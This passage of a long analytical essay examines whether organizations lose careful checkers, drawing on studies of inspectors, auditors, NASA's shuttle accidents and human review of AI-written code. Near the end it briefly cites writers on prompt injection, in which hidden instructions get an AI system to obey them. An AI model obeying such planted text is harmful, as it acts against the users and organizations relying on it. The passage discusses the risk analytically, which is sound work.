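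In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Elisabeth Kempf found a more encouraging pattern among analysts who judge how likely a security is to default. She linked their ratings to their later careers, and investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts. Kempf argues that the prospect of a bank job can encourage accuracy, although critics of such moves had worried that analysts would inflate ratings to please a future employer.

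Accuracy was probably easier to reward here because later events exposed bad ratings and the analysts' names could be linked to their work. Similarly, a broken windscreen could reveal a bad installation at Safelite and be traced to the installer. But the accurate analysts got their reward by leaving the rating agencies.

The studies support different effects, and some count against the filtering argument:

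| Study | Effect it supports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Wasserman | Promotion changes how people work: they grant more when they have less time | Cannot show whether strict examiners leave |
| Lemley and Sampat | Experienced examiners check less, but not because diligent ones left | Compares different people at one time |
| Langinier and Lluis | Promotion takes diligent people away from checking | Infers diligence from citations |
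| Burris | Managers favour people who don't challenge them | Measures ratings, not promotions |
| Hong and Kubik | Employers choose optimistic people, but also accurate ones | Concerns forecasts, not approvals |
| Kempf | Accurate people advance, but by moving to another employer | Errors are easier to trace than in most reviewing |

The evidence is therefore strongest for adaptation. A company that instead concludes that promotion favours careless people might replace its senior reviewers, keep the same targets, and get the same results.

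### Employers that count AI use

Some employers now evaluate staff partly on how much they use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Two months later, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who led Microsoft's developer division, had asked managers to include AI use in their assessment of each employee. Meta told staff it would assess their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Accenture was tracking some senior employees' log-ins to its AI tools and would consider their use of the tools in promotion decisions.

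These employers want people to learn tools that can save a lot of time, and an employee who refuses to try them may hold colleagues back. How this affects checking depends on what the employer counts. Suppose two of the bank's programmers each ask an agent for ten changes a week. One approves all ten, while the other finds that three are wrong and rewrites them by hand.

If the bank counts log-ins, the careful and careless programmers score the same. If it counts the share of finished work that AI produced, the careless programmer scores 100% and the careful one 70%. naviHealth's target for agreeing with its algorithm has the same problem. If the bank counts requests to the AI, the careful programmer could score higher by asking a second agent to test the first one's work. Meta's emphasis on impact could reward careful checking if managers count the errors a person kept out of the product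 as well as the work they shipped.

No known study has compared the catch rates of people who were promoted under these policies with those of people who were passed over.

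## Who leaves, and who is given the work

A careful reviewer who earns no credit can complain or leave. At the bank, the woman who spent fifty minutes on the rounding change could tell her manager that the targets leave too little time for checking, or she could look for another job. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and observed that exit can weaken voice. When quality declines, the people who care most about it are often the first to leave, provided they have somewhere better to go. They are also the people who would have complained most effectively, so the organization is under less pressure to improve once they are gone. In Hirschman's account, loyalty delays exit and gives complaints time to work.

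Debby Day, who worked at the insurer Cigna, spent three years asking how it measured the quality of its decisions, and then she retired. When someone like her leaves, her former managers hear fewer complaints and may take that as a sign that the targets are reasonable.

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a broader theory of who stays, called attraction-selection-attrition. He argued that people apply to organizations whose values resemble their own, organizations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out to fit badly leave. The staff therefore become more alike over time.

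This theory predicts that reviewers who don't match their team will leave, whether they are careful reviewers in a team that approves everything after a glance or quick ones in a team that takes an hour over each change. If this were the only effect, an industry would keep all its careful checkers but concentrate them in certain firms. Under the stronger filtering argument, careful people are at a disadvantage even in firms where most of their colleagues are careful too. Vehicle emissions testing is one of the few trades where researchers have been able to compare the two predictions, because its records track individual checkers from one employer to the next.

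### Emissions inspectors who change garages

Many US states require drivers to have their cars' exhaust tested, and some license private garages to do it. The driver chooses the garage, pays it and wants the car to pass. The law prescribes a strict procedure, but a skilled mechanic can make almost any car pass with temporary adjustments, or test a cleaner car in its place.

Garages have good reasons to tolerate this. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) cites research by the economist Thomas Hubbard, who found that private stations in California passed cars more readily than state-run ones and that customers were more likely to return to a station that had passed their car. An old car that stays on the road will also need more repairs. The exhaust harms people who are not at the garage to object.

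A machine measures the exhaust, so finding a fault takes little judgment. Emissions testing is therefore mainly evidence about whether people object when the results call for it, which is the other half of careful checking.

Pierce and Snyder (2015), in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, used records of more than six million tests that garages in one northern state carried out between 2001 and 2004. Each record identifies the inspector, so they could see when someone stopped testing at one garage and started at another. They asked whether inspectors who had been lenient before the move lasted longer in the new job. To measure leniency reliably, they required at least 500 earlier tests from both the inspector and the new garage. Only 241 hires met their conditions.

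Pierce and Snyder inferred fraud from pass rates rather than observing it directly. They adjusted the rates for the age and mileage of the cars, the county, the year and the number of earlier tests. If an inspector passed 95% of cars when the adjustments predicted 90%, they counted the extra five points as leniency. They called the more lenient half of inspectors "lenient" and the other half "strict", and divided the garages in the same way. Earlier studies had estimated that more than half of the cars at risk of failing passed fraudulently, which makes an even split plausible. But an inspector could also have a high pass rate for innocent reasons, such as customers who looked after their cars unusually well.

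On average, inspectors stayed at the new garage for the following times:

| | Strict inspector | Lenient inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Strict garage | 208 days | 252 days |
| Lenient garage | 239 days | 334 days |

Lenient inspectors stayed longer at both kinds of garage, by 96 days at lenient garages and 44 days at strict ones. Each group had only about 60 hires, so some of this could be chance. Judging by the published standard errors, the 96-day gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but the 44-day gap is not.

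These averages also understate how long people stayed, because 101 of the 241 inspectors were still in the job when the records ended. Pierce and Snyder allowed for this with a survival analysis, which estimates the risk of leaving at any given time. After all adjustments, lenient inspectors had a 34% lower risk of leaving than strict ones. Working at a lenient garage lowered the risk by 37%, regardless of the inspector.

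In the earlier model of 100 reviewers, if half of all recruits are strict and lenient people leave at 66% of the strict people's rate, the strict share of the staff eventually settles at about 40%. The model covers only one employer, though. A strict inspector who leaves one garage may go to another, so the trade as a whole could lose fewer strict people than any single garage does.

The effect was much weaker when Pierce and Snyder included everyone with at least five earlier tests. Among these 3,056 hires, lenient inspectors had only a 13% lower risk of leaving, which would bring the strict share down to about 46%. Part of the difference may come from poor measurement, because a typical inspector passes more than nine cars in ten and has roughly a 70% chance of passing five in a row. Five tests are therefore a poor measure of leniency, and if many strict inspectors are mislabeled, a real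 gap between the groups will look smaller than it is. But the 241 may also be unusual, and Pierce and Snyder describe the result for inspectors as mixed. They are more confident that lenient garages keep their staff longer.

It is also unclear why lenient inspectors stayed, partly because the records don't distinguish resignation from dismissal. A strict inspector might be fired for losing the garage customers, or might quit after tiring of arguments with angry drivers. A lenient one gets thanks, repeat business and sometimes a bribe. Inspectors and garages also choose each other, so lenient inspectors may differ from strict ones in ways the records don't show. If they are better mechanics, for example, a garage would want to keep them regardless of their leniency.

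### Fit and imitation

Pierce and Snyder's earlier paper, *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition*, used more than three million emissions tests. It reported that the match between an inspector's ethics and the garage's strongly influenced how long the inspector stayed, as Schneider's theory predicts. Their 2015 paper found no effect of the match. Strict inspectors at strict garages had the shortest stays of any combination, whereas strict inspectors would have stayed longest at those garages if the match had mattered most.

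The later result is too imprecise to rule out Schneider's theory. In the table, inspectors who matched their garage stayed an average of 26 days longer than those who didn't, but allowing for chance, the true figure could be anything from about 30 days shorter to more than 80 days longer. There was also a slight sign of sorting at hiring: 127 of the 241 inspectors joined a garage of their own kind, compared with about 120 expected by chance. This tendency was statistically significant in the larger samples. So inspectors and garages may tend to choose their own kind at hiring, even if a poor match does little to make inspectors leave.

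The 2008 study examined inspectors who worked at more than one garage, either in succession or at the same time. Pierce and Snyder estimated each garage's leniency from the tests that other inspectors had done there, so that an inspector's own results could not affect the estimate. They then compared each inspector's pass rates across garages and found that the rate shifted almost immediately towards that of colleagues at each one. The influence was strongest at large garages and corporate chains, and weakest for inspectors who did the most tests.

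This is fast adaptation. Some individual differences survived the move, which partly supports the filtering argument's first premise, that some checkers are lastingly more careful than others. But an employer that hires a strict inspector into a lenient garage should expect much of the strictness to disappear.

The 2008 result also makes the 2015 study harder to interpret, because that study treats each inspector's leniency as fixed. If inspectors copy their colleagues, some were labeled "lenient" only because they had come from lenient garages. They might then have stayed longer because they were willing to go along with whatever the garage did.

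Competition seems to increase the pressure on garages to pass cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars, and were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. A garage that employs a strict inspector is therefore likely to lose more customers if there are other garages nearby.

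### Auditors who report problems

A strict checker can also stay employed but be given less work. Financial auditors face this risk because the companies they audit choose and pay them, usually through a board committee. Since 2004, auditors of larger US public companies have had to report whether a client's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its accounts, have a serious weakness. An auditor who finds one issues an adverse opinion, which is useful to investors but embarrassing for the client's managers.

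*Auditor Realignments Accompanying Implementation of SOX 404 ICFR Reporting Requirements* (Ettredge, Heintz and colleagues, 2011) found that companies that received an adverse opinion were more likely to dismiss their auditor. These companies might only have resented the criticism, so *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) looked at clients that had received none. It found that audit offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly afterwards. According to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, client list growth at these offices was 2.8% lower, and they collected 4.2% less in fees.

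Cowle and Rowe (2019), a working version of the paper, used 4,996 yearly records of US audit offices from 2004 to 2016 and excluded every client that received an adverse opinion and then left. For each additional adverse opinion, client growth over the next year was 2.2 percentage points lower and fee growth was 6.1 points lower. The average office had about 13 clients, so the drop in client growth amounts to less than a third of one client. The drop in fee growth is more serious, because the average office's fees grew by only 5.4% a year. The effect was stronger when the criticized client was large or the weakness severe, and it had disappeared by the third year.

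Which clients stayed away matters more for the quality of checking than how many did. After an office issued adverse opinions, a smaller share of its remaining clients showed signs of a high risk of misstated accounts, so the strict auditors were left with companies that had less need of them. Clients that left such an office despite receiving a clean opinion tended to move to one that issued fewer adverse opinions.

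Cowle and Rowe conclude that risky companies avoid auditors with a reputation for criticism. An office that takes weak controls seriously might also turn risky clients away, which would produce a similar pattern. That explanation fits less well with the larger effect for prominent clients. Bad news about them spreads further, but it gives the office no obvious extra reason to refuse other business.

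An audit office's growth doesn't show what happens to the individual who objects. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) followed audit partners, the senior accountants who lead audits and sign off on them. Partners who had issued an adverse opinion on any client's internal controls were significantly more likely to be working on different clients the next year. Their new portfolios had lower fees and less prestige.

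Here the employer does the reassigning, presumably to keep clients happy. In *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, Bakke and Rowe (2026) add that the effects appear stronger when the criticized client is economically important to the firm, and at firms outside the Big Four. Poor auditing probably doesn't explain the reassignments, because an adverse opinion means that the auditor found a weakness and reported it. Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners* quotes the researchers' view that these opinions are "not likely to reflect lower audit quality".

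Of the evidence from other occupations, the partner study comes closest to showing that an individual checker loses work by objecting. Assigning work this way can filter out checkers even if nobody resigns.

Lenient auditors can also attract more work. Insurers estimate their future claims, and a small change in the estimate can turn a reported loss into a profit. Ege and Stuber (2022), in *Are auditors rewarded for low audit quality?*, identified audit offices that had plausibly let insurers adjust their estimates in this way. The more lenient offices later gained market share.

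Audit firms also act against partners whose missed errors come to light. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, found that when a company had to correct its published accounts, the partner who had led the audit was more likely to be replaced, both there and at other clients. At the time, the public did not know which partner had led which audit, so the other clients may not have known about the error. This suggests that the audit firms' own quality control led to the replacements.

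Reporting a weakness strains the partner's relations with the client at once, while keeping quiet hurts the partner only if someone else discovers the problem. Suppose a partner loses five times as much when an unreported weakness is discovered as when they report it themselves. A partner who cared only about income would still keep quiet unless more than one in five unreported weaknesses came to light.

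### Experts who check AI output

The evidence on people who review AI output is much thinner. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes organizations where employees use generative AI to produce reports, proposals and presentations, sometimes on subjects they know little about, and then ask an expert for a "sanity check". Someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the expert may need hours to correct it.

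Tate and Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington, estimate that a document's creator used to do about 80% of the work and its reviewer 20%, and they say these shares have now reversed. If so, a reviewer who could once keep up with four full-time creators can now keep up with only a quarter of one creator's output. Some experts respond by letting doubtful material through. Tate and Yang report that others suffer burnout and low job satisfaction, and that turnover is high. They warn that if the experts resign, they may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI output more and approve it faster.

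This would be the filtering argument in full, because both departures and hiring would lower the catch rate.

However, the article is a comment piece, not a systematic interview study. It draws on an industry panel for business students and on contact with unnamed organizations. Tate and Yang don't say how many people or organizations they heard from, how they chose them or how high turnover was. They also don't compare experts who check thoroughly with experts who approve quickly, and overload could drive out both. They expect that juniors could replace the experts who leave, but this fits poorly with their observation that junior staff are losing their jobs or not getting hired. It is reasonable to treat the article as an early warning from people close to the work, but it can't establish how common the pattern is.

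Layoffs could have a similar effect without anyone choosing to leave. A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Careful reviewers will be at a disadvantage if the company keeps the engineers with the highest visible output, but they may do well if it keeps those it trusts with the hardest problems.

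There is firmer evidence that AI can drive experts away from work where their expertise no longer stands out. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, over 17 months. According to The Daily Blog's *AI drives experts from online community*, users with high reputations left at an accelerating rate once generative AI became widely available. Ching's explanation is that AI makes expert and inexpert answers look alike, so experts get less recognition for their effort. These experts were not checking AI output, but reviewers face the same problem when a careful approval looks just like a careless one.

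Less established contributors still tended to leave before experts did, though the difference was shrinking. Stack Overflow's contributors are also unpaid, so they have less reason to stay than a salaried reviewer does, and some may have left because people were asking chatbots their questions instead.

### Who picks the checker

At the patent office, by contrast, Lemley and Sampat found that the examiners who left had not searched more than those who stayed. One important difference is that drivers choose their garage and companies choose their auditor, but inventors can't choose their examiner, so a strict examiner doesn't lose applications to a lenient one.

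This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the occupations differ in many other ways. Patent examiners have federal jobs, and many of those who leave become patent attorneys or agents. The researchers also measured carefulness differently in each case. Comparisons within emissions testing avoid some of these problems, and their results are consistent with the explanation. Private garages passed cars more readily than state-run stations, and garages with more competitors passed more cars. But these comparisons show how lenient the checking is, not whether strict inspectors are more likely to leave where customers have more choice.

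Preventing the people being checked from choosing their checker isn't enough if the employer also prefers one answer. Patients did not pick Debby Day to review their cases, and Cigna still put her under pressure. The audit partners lost clients because their own firms reassigned them.

In software, the author of a change can often ask a particular colleague to review it. Even when an AI agent wrote the change, the person who assigned the task usually wants it merged soon. Careful reviewers could therefore lose work to faster ones, even if nobody sets out to find a careless reviewer.

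Suppose half the reviewers on a large team are careful and half are quick. Each author keeps using the same reviewer until that reviewer objects, then picks someone at random from the whole team. One change in ten contains an error. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly objects to a few sound changes, which makes 12 objections per hundred changes. A quick reviewer catches 20% of the errors and makes three objections per hundred changes. Authors therefore leave careful reviewers four times as often as quick ones, and in the long run careful reviewers handle only a fifth of the changes. The team's catch rate falls from 50% to 32%, although nobody has resigned and every reviewer checks as before.

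This can happen much faster than attrition. Half of the shift happens within about nine changes per author, which is less than a week's work if an agent produces ten changes a week. The careful reviewers then complete fewer reviews, which a company that ranks people by output could hold against them.

Real authors may behave better than this. A driver gains nothing from a failed emissions test, but a programmer may be glad that a colleague found an error, especially if the programmer would otherwise have to fix it later. Authors who expect to fix their own mistakes have a reason to seek out careful reviewers, but that reason is weaker if another team handles the repairs or if the company judges authors by how many changes their agents complete.

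A company could check its own review records for this pattern by comparing how often authors ask for each reviewer again after an approval and after an objection. It should separate objections that proved right from those that proved wrong, because authors who avoid a reviewer after mistaken objections may just be saving time. If they also avoid reviewers who were right, the company is losing careful checking even if none of the careful checkers have left.

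## Normalization of deviance and safety culture

A team can check less carefully even if every careful reviewer stays and keeps the same share of the work, because the standard can slip. Reviewers who apply it conscientiously then approve things they would once have rejected. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because nothing bad has followed.

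Vaughan studied why NASA, the US space agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas in. The design allowed no damage to these rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents. When erosion appeared again, the engineers compared it with the erosion they had already accepted instead of with the original requirement.

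Vaughan found that this cycle repeated for years. A flight showed a sign of danger, NASA formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. NASA then used each safe return to justify the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likens NASA's record of past damage to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design.

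The space shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every launch had carried a 3% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 48%.

The clearest warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights and hot gas burned past the first ring in a joint and reached the backup ring. The engineers reasoned that the damage to the first ring was within their experience, the backup ring was intact, and Florida would rarely be so cold again. They knew they needed to test how cold affected the rings, but the tests had a low priority.

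A year later, the forecast for the Challenger launch was colder still. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay, but they had no test data to support it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked them, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. Thiokol's managers voted without their engineers to withdraw the objection. In terms of signal detection theory, the engineers could still recognize danger, but they needed far more evidence before an objection counted.

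The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) put more weight on poor communication. It found that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. If they had known everything, the Commission concluded, they would probably have postponed the launch. Better communication that night might have saved the crew. It would have helped less in earlier years, because the people who knew about the erosion were telling their superiors that the risk was acceptable. The Commission also reported, a decade before Vaughan's book, that managers first failed to recognize the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it.

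### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing 82 seconds after launch.

The shuttle was not designed to withstand foam strikes, but flights had survived many of them. NASA had come to see the damage as a repair job that delayed the next launch. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this strike a lower priority than earlier similar ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

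When engineers saw film of the foam strike on Columbia, they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but the engineers could not do that without the pictures. As before the Challenger launch, worried engineers had to prove that there was danger.

After Challenger, NASA appointed new directors at three of its main centres and reorganized its management, but the old practices returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore warned that NASA could not solve its problems "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". This seriously challenges the view that weak checking is the fault of the kind of people who do it. However, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the comparison is not independent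 support for her theory.

### Drift under pressure and drift between groups

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why standards tend to slip in one direction. Written rules leave workers some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. They prefer the variations that take less effort, and their managers prefer those that cost less. Both preferences push the work towards the point where it becomes unsafe. People often can't see where that point is, and eventually an ordinary variation passes it.

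Extra layers of protection can hide the drift. Suppose the bank's two reviewers both check the same 300 changes a year, three of which contain an error, and each independently catches 80% of errors. If one of them stops checking, there is still about an even chance that no error gets through all year. That reviewer saves a lot of time and may see no harm from it. If the other reviewer reasons the same way and also stops checking, all three errors get through. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences are likely to decay under constant pressure to cut costs, because breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect. Safety campaigns counteract this pressure only while they are running.

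*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned this account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. As with the simulated laboratories, this shows that the theory is coherent. Rasmussen's real examples, such as Chernobyl and the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations drift for years without a disaster, or how often a shortcut is a harmless improvement.

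Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes how people can gradually stop following rules even without pressure to save money. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The original orders for the no-fly zone had rules to prevent this. But the U.S. Army's *Practical drift and logistics policy* explains that units came and went, and each adjusted its routines to suit its own work. Dozens of sensible local changes gradually moved practice away from the orders, a process Snook calls "practical drift". It is most dangerous when groups have to rely on one another, because each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

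A bank's developers might assume that reviewers run the code, while the reviewers assume that the developers already have. Both groups could carefully do everything they believe is their job without anyone running the code.

### Whether the staff have to change

Vaughan's account, unlike the filtering argument, can hold even if no careful people leave or lose work. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her conclusion that "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" in which they could carry on despite the evidence. She told the magazine Astronomy that people at NASA followed every prescribed procedure. Some of the engineers who had worked on the O-ring problem tried to stop the launch.

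If Vaughan's engineers were still capable of recognizing danger, replacing them with equally capable people would not have restored the standard. The standard had changed through adaptation rather than selection. The engineers also believed they were meeting it, unlike a lazy reviewer who knowingly cuts corners.

Challenger isn't quite a clean example, though, because NASA had cut its safety staff before the accident, which changed the group of people who checked. The Presidential Commission was surprised to find that witnesses never mentioned the safety staff, and that nobody had thought to invite them to the discussion on the night before the launch. The engineers' standard slipped while they stayed in their jobs, but NASA also had fewer people whose job was to question it.

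The Columbia case also fits more than one explanation. New managers may have adopted the habits of the people around them, as emissions inspectors did when they changed garages. Or NASA may have tended to hire and keep people who fitted in, as Schneider's theory of attrition predicts. The investigators did not follow individual careers, so their evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

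### How shifting norms and departures could reinforce each other

Once a group's standard has dropped, a person who keeps to the old one looks slow or difficult. Such people get less credit and may be more likely to leave. When they do, the group loses people who remember the old standard, and newcomers learn the lower one.

Suppose five reviewers spend 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 minutes on each change, an average of 40. Every year the slowest one leaves, and a recruit copies the average of the four who remain. After five years the average is below 27 minutes, although no reviewer has sped up. The reviewer who leaves in the fourth year spends 35 minutes on each change, which is faster than the original average. If recruits instead arrived already used to spending 40 minutes, the average would fall to 34 and stay there.

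Challenger provides good support for the first link in this loop, that standards can slip without a change of staff. The most useful evidence for the rest concerns the quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who checked contractors' work on the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Kennedy's quality managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting work. Inspectors were supposed to help the contractor fix the fault instead, which left no record of it. From October 2000 to March 2003 they recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, or about one in 7,000, a rate that both technicians and inspectors doubted. Witnesses also said that managers played inspectors off against each other to get work accepted after one of them had refused it.

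A supplement in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003), which gives one member's views, cites testimony that the quality programme manager threatened inspectors who made unscheduled checks, even after an inspector had found equipment marked "ground test only" installed on a shuttle. The inspectors' job descriptions required such checks. This supports the second link, since people got into trouble for doing the job as written.

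The evidence that such people then leave is weaker. Kennedy added about 35 inspectors after a critical review in 2000, but by 2003 it had lost most of that increase through retirements, promotions, other departures and one death. The supplement does not compare the inspectors who left with those who stayed. Kennedy also gave its inspectors a lower pay grade than the NASA centres it was compared with, which could drive out inspectors regardless of how careful they were.

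An employer can punish people for objecting and later reverse its decision, as Thiokol did after the Challenger disaster. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, told the commission that they had opposed the launch. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he left the company. Thiokol sidelined McDonald, but put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress protested. Both men got in trouble for testifying publicly after a disaster, which is different from getting in trouble for checking routine work too slowly.

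Some evidence supports the last link, the loss of memory. The supplement reports that contractors' technicians at Kennedy sometimes had to train the inspectors who would then judge their work. A new inspector trained this way would learn the standard from the people it was meant to constrain. During Columbia's last flight, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage from a strike 400 times outside the model's validated range. Boeing was moving this work from California to Texas at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that more experienced engineers might have cautioned against using the model this way.

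The engineers lost touch with that experience because Boeing moved the work, which suggests that an organization can lose a standard even if careful people are no more likely to leave than anyone else. Similarly, Snook's military units rotated on a schedule. No known study has followed one group of checkers through the full cycle in which the standard drops, critics of the lower standard leave, and the standard drops further.

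### When an organization removes the inspection

An organization can also stop requiring a check. NASA's Kennedy Space Center cut the number of inspections that government staff had to perform by more than 80% after handing much of the work to a contractor. Marshall Space Flight Center cut its own from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Some of these inspections were probably redundant, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the cuts unrelated to the accident. But inspectors also could not get useful checks added. Two years before Columbia's last launch, they had asked for a final review of the main engines, and NASA had repeatedly refused for lack of staff.

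Boeing made similar plans for its airliners. In 2019 The Seattle Times reported that it intended to cut up to 900 quality inspectors over two years and rely more on improved tools and processes. Boeing argued that building planes correctly was better than looking for mistakes afterwards. That is reasonable if the new processes work and somebody verifies that they do.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 six minutes after take-off from Portland. Four bolts that should have held it were missing, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, CBS News reports. Boeing workers had opened the plug during production and closed it without the bolts. They left no proper record of the work, so nobody inspected the closed plug, according to *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*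 (2025) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. None of the technicians who were supposed to open and close such plugs was on shift.

The investigators blamed Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, according to FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. The accident shows that having careful inspectors is not enough if nobody sends them to look. An inspector could probably have noticed four missing bolts, but the investigators found that the inspection was missed because of missing paperwork. The accident is therefore not evidence that cutting inspectors let the mistake through. The Federal Aviation Administration told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had since "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing.

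### Organizations that hold their standards

Standards don't always slip. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organizations, which researchers call high-reliability organizations, expect mistakes, look for small signs of trouble, and have several people watch the same operation.

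Some organizations reward people who report problems. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe recount how a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day his superiors commended him in a formal ceremony, even though he had made the mistake himself and caused a costly delay. In Denmark, air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year until a 2001 reform protected them from punishment for reporting. The following year they filed more than 900. Most of the controllers were presumably the same people, so the increase seems to have come from existing staff reporting more.

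Aircraft carriers constantly lose and replace sailors, which Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) called the "paradox of high turnover". They suggested that training so many newcomers keeps a crew reviewing and questioning its procedures. So a standard can survive departures if the people who remain deliberately teach it.

Critics doubt that ordinary companies can copy this. Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Nancy Leveson (2004) pointed out that the researchers had observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain can stop flights without giving up much, and that air traffic controllers can keep planes on the ground when the sky is crowded. Most companies lose money when they stop. A mistake on a flight deck may also kill the crew at once, whereas an error in a bank's software may cost a stranger money months later. Even organizations this reliable can fail, and Snook calls the helicopter shootdown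 "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA could learn from three American organizations that managed high risk well, including the Navy's submarine programme. It wanted NASA to create an independent engineering authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule, that alone could grant exceptions to technical standards. A manager who needed a launch could then no longer approve an exception.

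### The same sequence in AI review

Suppose the bank requires reviewers to test every AI-written change to its interest calculations on last month's accounts. One day the accounts are unavailable, and a reviewer approves a ten-line change because it passed the automated tests. She writes down her reason, and nothing goes wrong. Each quarter the team relaxes its practice a little more, and each time it has a reason.

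Suppose 1% of the changes the team approves on the tests alone contain an error that the accounts would have revealed. One in four of these errors causes visible trouble in the same quarter, and the rest stay hidden until after the year ends.

| Quarter | What the team approves on the tests alone | Number of such changes | Chance that no trouble appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small changes, if the accounts are unavailable | 10 | 98% |
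| 2 | All small changes | 40 | 90% |
| 3 | All changes that the tests cover | 100 | 78% |
| 4 | Everything except changes the AI agent marks as risky | 200 | 61% |

The team has a 42% chance of getting through the whole year without visible trouble, and in such a year it will still have released two or three errors on average. It can learn almost nothing about its error rate from a quiet first quarter, because even if one in ten of the changes had been flawed, the quarter would have passed quietly 78% of the time. The team still treats that quarter as a precedent for the second. By December, a reviewer who follows the written rule and runs every change on the accounts is the slowest person on the team.

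In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) endorses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's term to AI. Both are concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text so that an AI system reads and obeys them. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about the danger before it causes economic harm serious enough to make headlines. Both writers argue by analogy about companies that release and use vulnerable systems, and they do not measure whether individual reviewers have lowered their standards.

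The analogy has an important limit, because the bank can go back and test its old approvals. NASA flew only a few shuttles a year and could not deliberately crash any to measure the true risk. If the bank ran all 350 of the year's unchecked changes on the accounts and found no errors, it could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%. It would then be relaxing the rule because of evidence rather than drift. But the reviewer who never stopped running the accounts is the person most likely to suggest this test.

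## Reviewing AI-written code: the software engineering evidence

Real software teams face the same pressure as the bank's fictional team because AI agents now propose changes faster than people can read them. A team can let changes wait, read each one less carefully, or allow software to approve some of them. These responses filter out careful reviewers only if those who keep reading carefully then lose work, promotions or jobs. Researchers have measured how hundreds of companies responded, but hardly anyone has recorded what happened to the careful reviewers.

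### More code to review

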